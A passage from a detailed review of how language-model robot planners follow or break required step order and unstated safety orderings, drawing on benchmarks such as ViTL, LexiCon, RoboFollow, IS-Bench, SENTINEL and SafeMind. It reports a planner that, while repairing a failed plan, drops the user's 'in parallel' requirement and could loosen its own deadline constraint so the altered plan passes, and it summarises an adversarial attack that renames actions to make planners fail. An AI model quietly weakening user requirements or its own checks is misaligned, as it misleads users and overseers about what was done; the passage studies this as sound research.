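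GPT-5.2 completed 88.3% of the commands when it acted as the planner. ViTL, which used the same model only to translate commands into formulas, completed 95.3% (1,906 of 2,000). These were all the commands that the model had translated correctly, so the automaton never failed when it had a correct formula. The model failed about two and a half times as often when it had to apply the rules at every decision as when it only had to write them down.

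The planner's failure rate hardly changed with the chance of finding an object, so bad luck in the search doesn't seem to have caused the failures. Liang and colleagues attribute them to reasoning errors, broken temporal constraints and stopping too early, but don't report how many each caused. Order violations therefore occurred in at most about 12% of runs under the experiment's scoring. That scoring is lenient on "then", because formulas like the one for the chair, couch and TV also accept a run in which the robot goes to the TV too early and then redoes the steps.

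These commands were also much more convoluted than most household requests, so 88.3% is probably too pessimistic for a simple request like "put the cup on the tray before you put it on the table". But the planner had a perfect list of what it had already done, which a real robot may not have.

The difference between the two methods would be hard to see on a robot that often fails to reach its target. ViTL's own navigation software found a single object in 54.1% of 2,000 simulated episodes. At that rate, a robot with a perfect planner would reach three objects in a row about 16% of the time. If navigation and planning failures were independent, the robot would succeed about 15% of the time with a planner that has a 95.3% success rate and about 14% with one that has an 88.3% rate, so a seven-point difference in planning would shrink to about one point.

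Liang and colleagues ran the complete system in two simulated homes where navigation to one object worked nearly 90% of the time. Over 50 episodes that both methods completed, ViTL's path averaged 25.45 metres and the planner's averaged 30.05 metres. This comparison measures efficiency and provides no further evidence on order violations, because it leaves out every run that failed.

### Two failed commands from ViTL

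Liang and colleagues print two of the planner's failures in full. In the first, the robot could complete any one of three routes: toilet then bed, couch then chair, or potted plant then TV. It also had to obey three prohibitions: no TV before a bed, no toilet before a couch, and no couch before a TV.

The planner visited the TV, the bed, the couch and the chair, in that order. It completed the second route, couch then chair, and followed the rule that the TV must come before the couch. But the bed must also come before the TV, and the planner visited it second. Of the 24 possible orders for these four objects, only bed, TV, couch, chair satisfies the command.

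In the second case, the three routes were:

- couch, toilet, bed, chair
- bed, then either a potted plant or a toilet
- TV, potted plant, couch

The planner was not allowed to visit a couch before a toilet, a bed before a TV, or a potted plant before a chair. It went to the TV, toilet, couch, bed and chair, then declared the task done. It broke none of the prohibitions and visited every object on the first route, but that route requires visiting a toilet after the couch, and the planner visited the toilet only before the couch.

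On the first route, the robot has to visit a toilet twice because the prohibition also requires a toilet before the couch: TV, toilet, couch, toilet, bed, chair. A planner that ticks objects off a list would miss the second visit. The robot could also have taken the much shorter second route, as ViTL did with TV, bed, toilet.

| Run | Completes a route? | Prohibitions with weak until | Prohibitions with strong until |
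|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, ViTL: bed, potted plant, TV | yes | pass | fail |
| Case 1, planner: TV, bed, couch, chair | yes | fail | fail |
| Case 2, ViTL: TV, bed, toilet | yes | pass | fail |
| Case 2, planner: TV, toilet, couch, bed, chair | no | pass | pass |

The robot could still have recovered from the second failure but not the first. In the first, once the robot reached the TV, no later visit could satisfy the command. In the second, the robot had already been to the bed when it stopped, so going back to the toilet would have completed the route. Liang and colleagues classify this case as premature termination, but it could just as fairly be described as visiting the right objects in the wrong order. Splitting the 11.7% into order violations and early stopping would require a rule for such runs.

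The last two columns of the table show a problem with the printed formulas, which express each prohibition with U, the usual symbol for strong until. Under that reading, ¬toilet U couch requires the robot to reach a couch at some point, and ¬plant U chair requires it to reach a chair, but ViTL's path omits the required visit in both cases. The paper presents both paths as correct, but they satisfy the formulas only if U means weak until.

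The paths do match the English sentences. A robot that never goes to a potted plant has obeyed the instruction not to reach one until it has reached a chair. The most likely explanation is that the experiment treated "until" as weak, though the printed formulas or paths could also differ from what the software used. Anyone repeating the experiment with standard LTL software, which treats U as strong, would reject these two correct runs.

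The formulas also lack brackets around the three routes. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the prohibitions would apply only to the last route. The planner's run in the first case would then pass, because couch then chair is a complete route by itself. The table assumes that the prohibitions apply to all three routes, as the English commands require.

Quartey found that two older systems, Code as Policies and NLMap-SayCan (which builds on SayCan), were good at producing subgoals in sequence but struggled with strict temporal constraints, such as avoiding one object while approaching another.

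### Frontier models in late 2026

The newest models can complete many robot tasks, but the main benchmarks provide little evidence of whether they follow a required order. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, a test with ten household and light industrial tasks on a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes, may keep the notes and code it writes, and then attempts ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit, and Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes.

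Of the nine tasks that involve handling something, only the toy piano has a success rule that checks a sequence. The last keys pressed must match a given melody, so a robot can still succeed if it plays wrong notes and starts again. Astra did this task perfectly, and most of the other models played the whole melody in most episodes. This is good evidence that current models can carry out a sequence written out for them, but weaker evidence that they can follow instructions like the one with the cup, where the planner has to work out the order from a sentence.

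The other eight depend on results, such as a box resting on the correct shelf, an abacus showing the right sum, or enough water in every plant pot. The tenth task is to walk to a goal without moving any packages, which restricts the whole run but doesn't require one step before another. The hardest tasks were hard for physical reasons. In 90 episodes, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no run ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

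*Embodied First Exam* is larger and has more tasks with several stages. Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 difficult tasks. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6% when it had only the robot's sensors and could not normally reset the simulation. Of the 456 tasks, 391 also came in an easier version that gave the agent full access to the simulator's state and unlimited resets. GPT-6 Astra solved 77.5% of those 391 tasks in the easier version and 30% in the sensor-only version.

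For 427 of the tasks, Wang and colleagues drew a graph of the stages and the order in which the robot must complete them. They used these graphs to label where failed attempts went wrong, while a separate program decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Their main results don't include an order-violation rate, which would be hard to interpret anyway because many attempts ended before order could matter. With sensors only, the first stage was the most common point of failure in 65% of the tests that had a single such point. On tasks with several stages, the three strongest agents completed no stage in 27% to 36% of their failed attempts, and the five weaker agents completed none in 44% to 64%.

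Much of the difficulty in *Embodied First Exam* came from stages that need precision, such as fitting parts together, so the low scores are not a sign that frontier models confuse the order of steps. In assembly stages, the failure rate across all eight agents rose from 34% with full simulator access to 80% with sensors only. As robots get better at such stages, more of them will get far enough to do something in the wrong order, and order violations could become a larger share of the remaining failures.

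### Order failures on physical robots

Evidence from physical robots consists mostly of individual incidents. Lima and colleagues told their robot to put a multimeter in a box and take the box to a table. In most runs the o3 model planned sensibly, having the robot find the multimeter, pick it up, find the box, put the multimeter in and drive to the table. Occasionally, though, the robot put the box down without first checking for free space.

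The planner's instructions required it to check for space before placing anything. They also listed past mistakes to avoid, including placing an object after noticing that its information about the scene was out of date. The same fault still appeared in the longer trial, in which the robot moved everything to one table. Lima and colleagues found that they often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the planner still occasionally broke them. The prompt also specified when to check for unexpected events, but the planner made these checks irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession.

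Lima and colleagues give no rates, because they designed the trials as demonstrations. Some ordered tasks went well. In one scenario, tested only in simulation, a garden robot had to check its battery and leave its charging station before driving to a series of plants, and they saw no problems. The blind placements are more worrying, because they typically did no harm and a final-state check would have passed them.

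Sim and colleagues ran ten of their tasks on a Toyota service robot. All ten plans were valid, and the robot completed six. The other four failed during execution, for example because the camera didn't recognise a bottle of green tea. Ten tasks are too few to show that order violations are rare. A planner that broke the order in one task out of five would have about an 11% chance of completing ten plans without an order violation.

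In one of the four failures, the robot began a step too early even though its plan had the steps in the right order. It had to go to a person who was waving and then interact with them. Errors in its estimate of its own position added up, so it stopped some distance from where it should have been and began the interaction anyway.

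## Why planners break the order

The robot that began its interaction too early had a correct plan but a wrong estimate of its own position. When the planner gets the order wrong, the cause is harder to find, because a log shows which step came too early but not why. Several causes are plausible, and they need different fixes. For example, a planner that has no record of its past steps needs a better prompt, while one that drops a requirement during a repair needs someone to check the repaired plan.

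### Too many constraints at once

Each added constraint is another one the planner can break. Mantenoglou and colleagues built LexiCon to vary the number of constraints. It has five simulated environments: BabyAI (an agent moves through rooms, opens doors and carries objects), Blocksworld (an arm rearranges stacks of blocks), Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages), Sokoban (an agent moves boxes onto targets) and AlfWorld (household tasks such as washing and slicing an apple). Each environment has 150 problems, 30 for each constraint count (1, 3, 5, 7 and 10).

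The software first solves a problem without constraints. It then adds constraints that make the shortest solution longer but leave the problem solvable. In one BabyAI problem, the agent must reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. The software adds three constraints: the green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that point or later. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

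The models had to write the shortest valid plan. A program matched each step to a legal action, checked the plan against the constraints and compared its length with the known minimum. The middle column below gives the results for OpenAI's o3 in Blocksworld. The last column shows what would happen if o3 had a separate 24% chance of failing on each constraint.

| Constraints | Shortest valid plan found | Expected from separate 24% risks |
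|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% |
| 7 | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 6% |

With only 30 problems per row, chance could explain the differences between the columns. The fall from 76% to 0% doesn't prove that a large number of constraints overloads the model, since ordinary slips would add up to much the same result. But the calculation assumes that the constraint caused every failure in the first row. If the puzzle itself caused some of them, the risk per constraint is lower, and the observed fall is steeper than that risk would predict. Longer plans or a real overload would then have to explain the rest of the fall.

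The percentages also don't measure how often models broke an ordering constraint. A valid plan that is one step too long counts as a failure, although most models found no valid plan of any length for most problems with ten constraints. The constraints also include permanent prohibitions. Mantenoglou and colleagues print three failed plans for the BabyAI problem, and only the one by DeepSeek's R1 ignored a constraint (the one about the box). In the other two, o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put an object down while facing a door, perhaps because it had lost track of the state.

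The percentages don't describe current planners, because newer models have replaced all the models in this test, including the latest, GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.2 still failed some of ViTL's commands, which combined several ordering rules.

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added a one-sentence constraint to problems from Blocksworld and from CoinCollector, where an agent searches a house for a coin. This roughly halved performance across four reasoning models. One such constraint requires that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block moves immediately afterwards. Only some of the constraints concern order, and a few make the problem unsolvable, but the result shows that the number of constraints can't fully explain the failures.

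### A constraint on the past, a choice from the present

*VagueBench* (2026) describes a planner's decision at step t as a function f(I, oₜ, hₜ), where I is the instruction, oₜ is the current observation and hₜ is the history of the run. Whether a step would break an ordering constraint often depends on hₜ, but the planner's prompt may leave out this history.

Suppose the robot must put the cup on the tray and then move it to the table. The robot will be holding the cup, with both the tray and the table empty, once before it puts the cup on the tray and again after it picks the cup up from there. A planner that receives only I and oₜ has the same input both times, so it has no basis for choosing the tray first and the table second. If it always chooses the tray, it never finishes, and if it always chooses the table, it breaks the order.

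Choosing at random doesn't help much. If the planner picks the tray with probability p each time, it keeps the order with probability p, but it puts the cup on the tray an average of p/(1 − p) times before moving it to the table. To keep the order in 90% of runs, it would have to put the cup on the tray nine times on average. A more capable model would have the same problem because it would lack the same information.

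This problem mostly doesn't arise when the order is physically forced, since a camera image can show whether a drawer is open. The planner prompt in *CausGround* (2026) suits that kind of order. It tells the model to look for unmet prerequisites and to choose the next action from the current image, the instruction, a description of the world state and stored knowledge about what actions do. The prompt would work for the cup only if the world state included a fact about the past, such as "the cup has been on the tray".

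A planner without a history is certain to have this problem, but many planners, including SayCan's, have one. ViTL's planner also had a history and still failed some of its commands. In LexiCon, the models wrote the whole plan themselves, so every earlier step was in their context, but they still lost track of the state.

### Habit or the scene outweighs the instruction

A planner may have the instruction and the history but still choose the step that usually comes next or that the scene suggests. The clearest evidence comes from a lower level of the robot's software, the action policies, which are networks that turn images and a short instruction directly into movement. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them.

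They argue that many benchmarks hide the problem because each scene allows only one sensible task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. They measure this with *scene entropy*, the average number of bits needed to identify the task once the scene is known:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t|s) log₂ p(t|s)

Here p(s) is the share of training examples with scene s, and p(t|s) is the share of those that show task t. A scene with one task has an entropy of 0 bits, and a scene with 16 equally common tasks has 4 bits. LIBERO, an existing set of robot benchmarks, averages 0.88 bits over four groups of tasks, and two of the groups score 0. RoboFollow has 75 training tasks that share six starting scenes, for an average of 3.78 bits.

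Guo and colleagues trained the policies on these tasks, then moved objects, changed the instructions, or did both. The changed tasks required only movements that the policies had practised. The table gives the Intent Score of π0.5, the policy with the highest average. This score measures whether the robot goes for the right thing, even if it then fumbles.

| Type of instruction | As trained | Blank instruction | Scene changed | Instruction changed | Both changed |
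|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99% | 16% | 46% | 58% | 45% |
| Object properties | 100% | 17% | 78% | 32% | 34% |
| Routes and orientation | 85% | 6% | 67% | 30% | 43% |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84% | 20% | 34% | 34% | 23% |

The blank-instruction column shows that π0.5 used the words in familiar scenes. But it seems to have used them as a label for a practised movement, because its scores fell sharply when the scene or the wording changed. The new instructions in the third row can mean the same as the old ones. For example, one replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route in that scene.

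The last row includes commands such as "first do A then do B", but it combines them with negation and conditions, so it doesn't give a rate for order alone. These policies are also much smaller than the language models that plan for robots. The results matter for ordered tasks because a planner may pass its commands to such a policy, as Pigey's does. Even if the planner issues the commands in the right order, the robot can still perform a familiar action instead of the one commanded.

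A stronger vision-language model in the policy did not solve this. The model underlying π0.5 correctly answered at most 3 of 20 questions about one scene. Guo and colleagues built another policy around a model that correctly answered 19 of the 20, but that policy also did badly when they changed the scene or the instruction.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found a similar gap between understanding and use in language models. They changed the names of the actions, objects and properties in simple planning problems but left the rules alone. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a language model can no longer rely on familiar patterns, such as "holding" following "pick up".

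In one task, the agent has to pick up a key and then open a locked door. With ordinary names, DeepSeek's R1 wrote a successful plan 83% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 93%. With random English words, these rates fell to 73% and 57%. Obadinma and Zhu then trained a small language model to invent names that made planners fail, and success fell to 14% for R1 and 16% for o4-mini. Letting the models act one step at a time and observe the result raised success to only 53% and 40%.

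Yet R1 could translate most of the names back into ordinary words when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to, and it then planned well with its own translations. They tested this in a task where the agent only has to go to an object. In that task, the most damaging names also reduced R1's use of self-correcting words such as "wait" from about 61 per answer to about 4, but in Blocksworld this number hardly changed.

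The study measures plan success, so it doesn't show how many of the failed plans tried the door before the key. An attacker chose the names, and ordinary robot software is unlikely to contain names as misleading. But even random words lowered success, which is a good reason to give skills plain names that describe what they do.

### A repair that drops the requirement

A planner can start with a correct plan and break the order while fixing something else. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, describe a case in which two trucks had to drive to their destinations in parallel. The language model wrote a plan and a set of formal constraints, and another program tried to find movements that satisfied both. If that program failed, it reported the reason and the model tried again.

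The direct routes crossed, and the trucks would have collided. In one run, the model kept the trucks moving at the same time and changed their routes. The first detour was too long for the 20-second deadline, but the next attempt gave each truck a 20-metre route and kept them at least about seven metres apart. In other runs, the model responded to the collision report by sending one truck after the other. The program reported no error because the new plan was safe and feasible, but the plan was no longer what the user had asked for.

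A deadline should normally expose this change. Each direct route is about 14 metres long and the trucks travel at one metre per second, so two trips in sequence take about 28 seconds. But the model also writes the constraints and can revise them after a failure. If it loosens the deadline, or if the mission never had one, the new plan can go ahead.

"In parallel" is a requirement about timing, not an ordering constraint, but the planner could drop the cup's ordering constraint in the same way. If the robot reports that it can't reach the tray, the planner may respond by taking the cup straight to the table. The error message contains a description of the obstacle but not the reason the tray was in the plan.

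Dai and colleagues don't count these cases, but their results put an upper limit on them for GPT-5. Of 140 runs, 128 produced workable movements, and 123 of those satisfied the original mission. So at most five runs ended with a dropped requirement, and some of those may have failed for other reasons. Repair also does far more good than harm. In a scene where drones had to visit rooms under complex ordering rules, GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of runs with replanning and 15% without it.

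### Scores that depend only on the final state

If training rewards only the final state, a planner gets the same reward whether or not the cup goes to the tray first. Adding a small penalty for each action would push the planner towards skipping the tray. Suppose the planner earns 1 point for a cup on the table and loses c points for each action. Moving the cup to the tray and then to the table takes four actions (pick, place, pick, place) and earns 1 − 4c, while moving it straight to the table takes two and earns 1 − 2c.

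If training rewards only the final state, a robot that reaches into a closed drawer never gets the reward, but one that ignores the user's requested order still can if it reaches the right final state. Such training could therefore produce a planner that is good at following physically necessary order but unreliable at following the order a user asks for.

The evidence for this cause is mostly argument. Guo and colleagues make the related point that a final-state score can reward a robot that did the wrong things along the way, and they score each stage separately. But they don't compare training on final states with training on order. Their policies learned from demonstrations of complete movements, so rewards for final states can't explain why those policies failed.

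Rewards for individual steps, the subject of *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), could provide the missing signal, but only if they depend on the order the user asked for. If an action earned a reward just for being possible, every step of the run that skips the tray would earn one.

Even when final-state scores aren't used in training, a developer who uses them to choose a planner may pick one that often puts steps in the wrong order.

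### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can produce the same faulty run, so the way to separate them is to change one thing and run the task again.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too many constraints | Add constraints that the correct plan already satisfies | Success falls, although the plan need not be any longer |
| Missing history | Add a line such as "the cup has already been on the tray" when it is true | The violations stop |
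| Habit or the scene | Keep the scene and reverse the order in the instruction | The planner takes the same first step |
| Repair | Check the first plan and every revision against the original instruction | The first plan passes and a revision fails |
| Final-state rewards | Train one copy on final states and another on whole traces | The copy trained on final states breaks the order more often |

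LexiCon would need only a small change to run the first of these tests. Its generator discards constraints that the unconstrained plan already satisfies, because they don't make the problem harder. If adding those constraints still lowered success, longer plans could not be the reason.

Changing "before" to "after" in "Put the cup on the tray before you put it on the table" reverses the required order, but both versions mention the tray first. A planner that follows the order of mention will take the same first step for both, and so will one that follows habit. To tell these planners apart, a test of habit also needs to swap "tray" and "table", since only the planner that follows the order of mention will then change its first step.

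*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a way to run this kind of test in the middle of a task. The method records a policy's inputs at each decision during a successful run, then feeds them back with only the instruction changed. The robot doesn't carry out the new actions. Because the scene and the robot's position are identical, any difference in the actions must come from the instruction.

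The planner in ViTL had a history, so missing history did not cause its ordering errors. Faulty repair is also an unlikely cause, because failed searches hardly affected the results. The remaining explanations are the complexity of the commands, habit and the effects of training, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

### Better reasoning or a search outside the model

One view is that stronger reasoning will solve the problem. The best evidence for this is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the problems had hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best conventional planning program, which solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

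Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 231 of the problems after Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random strings, about 6% fewer than with the original names. R1 solved 41% fewer in the same test. Better models therefore seem to depend less on familiar names, although random strings are easier to handle than names chosen to mislead. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) gives a smaller example of progress. Gemma 3 planned to pour into an upside-down bowl, while the newer Gemma 4 planned to turn the bowl over first.

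These results concern order that is physically forced. In the competition problems, an action is impossible if tried too early, and any plan that reaches the goal counts. The results could still apply to an order the user states, because the method of Bonassi and colleagues turns such a constraint into an ordinary planning problem, which a model that is good at ordinary problems might then solve.

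Some evidence also suggests that reasoning improves unevenly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,040 planning questions in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. Larger size and longer reasoning helped models judge whether an action was possible and what it would change. They helped much less with deciding which states were reachable and finding *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan. "The cup is on the tray" is a landmark of the cup task, so this weakness could matter for ordered tasks. But the largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and frontier models may not share the weakness.

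The opposing view is that a separate program should search for the plan. In LexiCon, R1 tended to write one valid plan and then try to shorten it, whereas a search program keeps several alternatives open. Goebel and Zips (2025) found in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that the best language models solved 63.4% of 93 problems, while the conventional planner Fast Downward solved all but two. Every model struggled to plan for a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time and must clean each glass before filling it. Newer models have outperformed those in the study.

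More recent results depend on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models write the problem in PDDL and a conventional planner solves it. With GPT-5.4, this method solved every problem in three of four test sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than GPT-5.4 solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the method.

When the user states the order, ViTL is the most direct evidence for running the search outside the model, because its automaton completed every command that GPT-5.2 had translated correctly. The weak point is the translation. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models translated video game testers' goals correctly 92% to 96% of the time. Ordering constraints may be harder to translate than those goals. In the study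 by Huang, Mohan and colleagues, the added sentence also hurt performance when the model only wrote the formal problem and a separate program solved it.

Designers can reduce some translation errors by telling the model what to look for. A prompt in *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) tells the model to make ordering constraints hard requirements and to remove shortcuts that would let a plan break a rule and incur a penalty afterwards. Without these instructions, the search program could choose a plan that goes straight to the table because it scores well even with the penalty.

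Which method is better therefore depends on which error is more common. If the search always succeeds once it has the right formula, it is better whenever the model translates instructions correctly more often than it follows them by itself, as was the case in ViTL. With a translation accuracy of 80%, however, GPT-5.2 would have done better without the search, since it completed 88.3% of the commands by itself.

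## When the order is unstated and protects people or property

People rarely spell out safety rules when they ask for something. Someone who wants an apple on a plate doesn't add "and wipe the plate first if it's dirty". Many of these unspoken rules concern order, because an ordinary action is often safe only after something else has happened. For example, a robot should move a nearby oil bottle away before turning on a burner, and turn the burner off before leaving the kitchen.

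*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides safety rules into pre-cautions, which must hold before a risky step, and post-cautions, which the robot must take after it. The final state may not show that a pre-caution was taken too late. If the robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes off the stains, the plate ends up as clean as if the robot had wiped it first.

A post-caution has the form G(on → F off), meaning that whenever the stove is on, it must later be off. A pre-caution must hold at the moment of the risky step, because a burner that was clear ten minutes ago may have a towel beside it now. Lima and colleagues' robot, for example, must have its arm retracted whenever its base drives.

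A planner has to infer an unstated constraint as well as obey it. If it puts an apple on a dirty plate, it may have failed to detect the dirt, or detected it and gone ahead anyway. Telling the planner the rule and running the task again is one way to distinguish the two cases.

### Telling the planner the rule

Lu and colleagues did this in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards, about a quarter of which call for a pre-caution. Some hazards appear only during the task, like a stain the robot can't see until it opens the cabinet. They tested each model with three prompts: a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the hazards before planning, and the exact safety conditions. In the table, the number of unsafe runs is the difference between the two columns before it.

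| Model and prompt | Goal reached | Reached safely | Reached unsafely | Pre-cautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 47.5% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, list hazards first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o, exact conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, list hazards first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 62.9% |
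| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 7.5% | 100% |

Once the models had the exact conditions, they took nearly all the pre-cautions, so most of their earlier failures came from not recognising the hazard. The experiment doesn't show whether they had overlooked the stain or had seen it without realising it mattered, because a condition such as "the stains are removed" reveals both that the stain is there and that it matters.

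Asking GPT-4o to list the hazards greatly reduced how often it reached the goal unsafely, but didn't increase how many tasks it completed safely.

Post-cautions were much easier. GPT-4o took 81.5% of them with only the general reminder. Lu and colleagues suggest that a planner can work out a post-caution from its own list of past actions, such as "turn on stove", whereas a pre-caution usually depends on noticing something in an image.

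The last column of the table counts only the conditions that a run triggered, so a model that rarely reaches the risky step can still score well. With the exact conditions, one smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, took 100% of the pre-cautions but completed under 2% of the tasks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating the denominator of each safety rate and reporting separate figures for hazards the robot detected and for all hazards.

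### SENTINEL: three levels of testing

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for the stage at which a safety requirement gets lost. They test whether a model can translate the requirement from English into LTL, whether its plan satisfies the formula, and whether the simulated robot's movements satisfy it. The table shows the four strongest models. For the last four columns, the prompt included the safety rules as formulas.

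| Model | Ordering rules understood | State rules understood | Safe plans | Plans reaching the goal unsafely | Safe trajectories | Trajectories reaching the goal unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 73.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.8% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 50.2% | 86.5% | 10.8% | 6.2% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.9% | 78.9% | 96.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 46.6% |

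The models interpreted ordering rules almost perfectly. They made more errors with rules about states, especially conditional ones such as keeping the oven closed while it is on unless the oven mitts are in use. Performance fell by far the most between the plan and the trajectory, and only 2% to 4% of trajectories reached the goal safely.

The levels used different tests, so this drop doesn't mean that the robots abandoned safe plans. The plans were for VirtualHome, which represents a home mostly as symbols. The trajectories were in a more physical simulator, with rules about, for example, the distance between a candle and toilet paper. Zhan and colleagues first watched where the robot went and then placed hazards by hand along its path or at its destination. The language model gave only a target coordinate, and a conventional program computed the shortest path there, so either could have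 caused an unsafe trajectory.

Most of the ordering rules that Zhan and colleagues print require an appliance or a flame to be off eventually, so the results are better evidence about switching things off than about removing hazards first. All four models translated at least 94% of the ordering rules correctly, but the test gave them each rule in English, so this is no evidence that they would think of a precaution unprompted.

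The planning prompt without safety rules is a better test of what the models already knew. Between 68% and 83% of the plans were still safe, and adding the formulas raised each model's rate by 6 to 13 percentage points. For trajectories, the formulas raised DeepSeek's safety rate from 6.8% to 15.4% but made little difference to the other three models' rates.

One printed prompt also shows how a goal can conflict with a safety order. The task is to cook some food, and the goal state has the oven on, but a safety rule requires that whenever the oven is on, it is later off. No plan can satisfy both at the end of a run. The high planning scores suggest that the scoring software avoids this conflict somehow, but task writers can avoid it themselves by making "the food is cooked" the goal and leaving the oven's final state to the safety rule.

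### SafeMind: inferring an order and obeying one

*SafeMind* (2025) has separate tasks for unstated and stated constraints. Each of its 498 Order-Fix tasks combines a picture with an instruction in three or four parts, whose order may be missing or wrong. The planner must work out the safe order and complete every part. For example, it should chop the vegetables and fill the pot with water before it turns on the stove, so that the pot doesn't heat up empty.

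The 750 Req-Align tasks state their constraints. One task requires the robot to pour oil into the pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. Others forbid an action or require one action before another.

The benchmark reports safety and completion separately, but the two rates together give a range for the share of runs that were both complete and unsafe. On Order-Fix, GPT-4o completed 99.8% of the tasks and was safe on 61.1%, so between 38.7% and 38.9% of its runs reached the goal unsafely. The table gives the ranges, rounded. SafeMindAgent is GPT-4o with three added safety modules.

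| Planner | Order-Fix: safe | Order-Fix: completed | Order-Fix: completed unsafely | Req-Align: safe | Req-Align: completed | Req-Align: completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 99.8% | 39% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 7–10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.3% | 98.9% | 35–36% | 90.7% | 94.3% | 4–9% |
| SafeMindAgent | 78.5% | 99.4% | 21–22% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 6–8% |

GPT-4o and Claude thus completed Order-Fix tasks unsafely roughly four or more times as often as Req-Align tasks. The tasks also differ in other ways, but this fits the IS-Bench finding that planners follow a safety rule far more reliably when they are told the rule.

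SafeMindAgent's modules address the two problems separately. One retrieves written safety rules that match the instruction, such as a rule to keep electronics away from water because they can short-circuit. A second retrieves rules that match the plan and the scene. The third compares the finished list of actions with the rules and the instruction, and has the planner revise the list if it finds a violation.

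| Modules in use | Order-Fix: safe | Req-Align: safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Rules for the instruction | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Rules for the instruction and the scene | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Both, plus the action check | 78.5% | 92.5% |

The written rules provided nearly all of the gain on unstated orders, while the action check provided nearly all of the gain on stated constraints. The rules came from 300 tasks that were excluded from the test but belonged to the same benchmark, so they probably matched the hazards in the test better than a general safety manual would. Safety on Order-Fix was 65.5% when the rules came only from tasks about harmful instructions, and 77.6% when they came from an equally large mix that included ordering tasks.

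Time limits were the hardest constraints to satisfy. On Req-Align, SafeMindAgent was safe on 98.0% of the constraints about which action comes first but only 84.0% of those about time. Language models often miscounted steps. A single step in the plan could also become several actions, so the detailed list of actions could break a time limit that the plan had met.

Written rules don't help much with time limits because a safe limit depends on the situation. How soon a robot must finish cooking rice depends on the type of rice, the heating speed and the other tasks under way, and manuals rarely give a number. *SafeMind* therefore puts each time limit in the instruction and uses the action check to enforce it.

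The paper describes this check as observing actions in real time, but in its published algorithm the check finishes before the robot receives the list. The check can count the steps between switching on the stove and pouring the oil, but it can't detect that one of them has taken five minutes. To enforce a limit in seconds, a robot needs a clock and a monitor that runs during the task.

### VestaBench: several constraints at once

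*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) tests language models on household tasks with several goals and safety conditions. In one task, the robot must make toast and put it on a plate. The instruction doesn't mention that the bread is already in the toaster or that the toaster must be off afterwards.

Of the 100 tasks in the larger set, 30 ask for something harmful, such as cleaning a computer with dishwashing liquid, and the robot should refuse them. The other 70 are ordinary requests. The table shows how GPT-4.1 mini did on those 70 when it could try again after criticism from the stronger GPT-4.1. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

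| Complexity | Tasks | Goal reached | Reached safely | Reached unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 21 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Medium | 37 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| High | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 70 | 52 | 36 | 16 |

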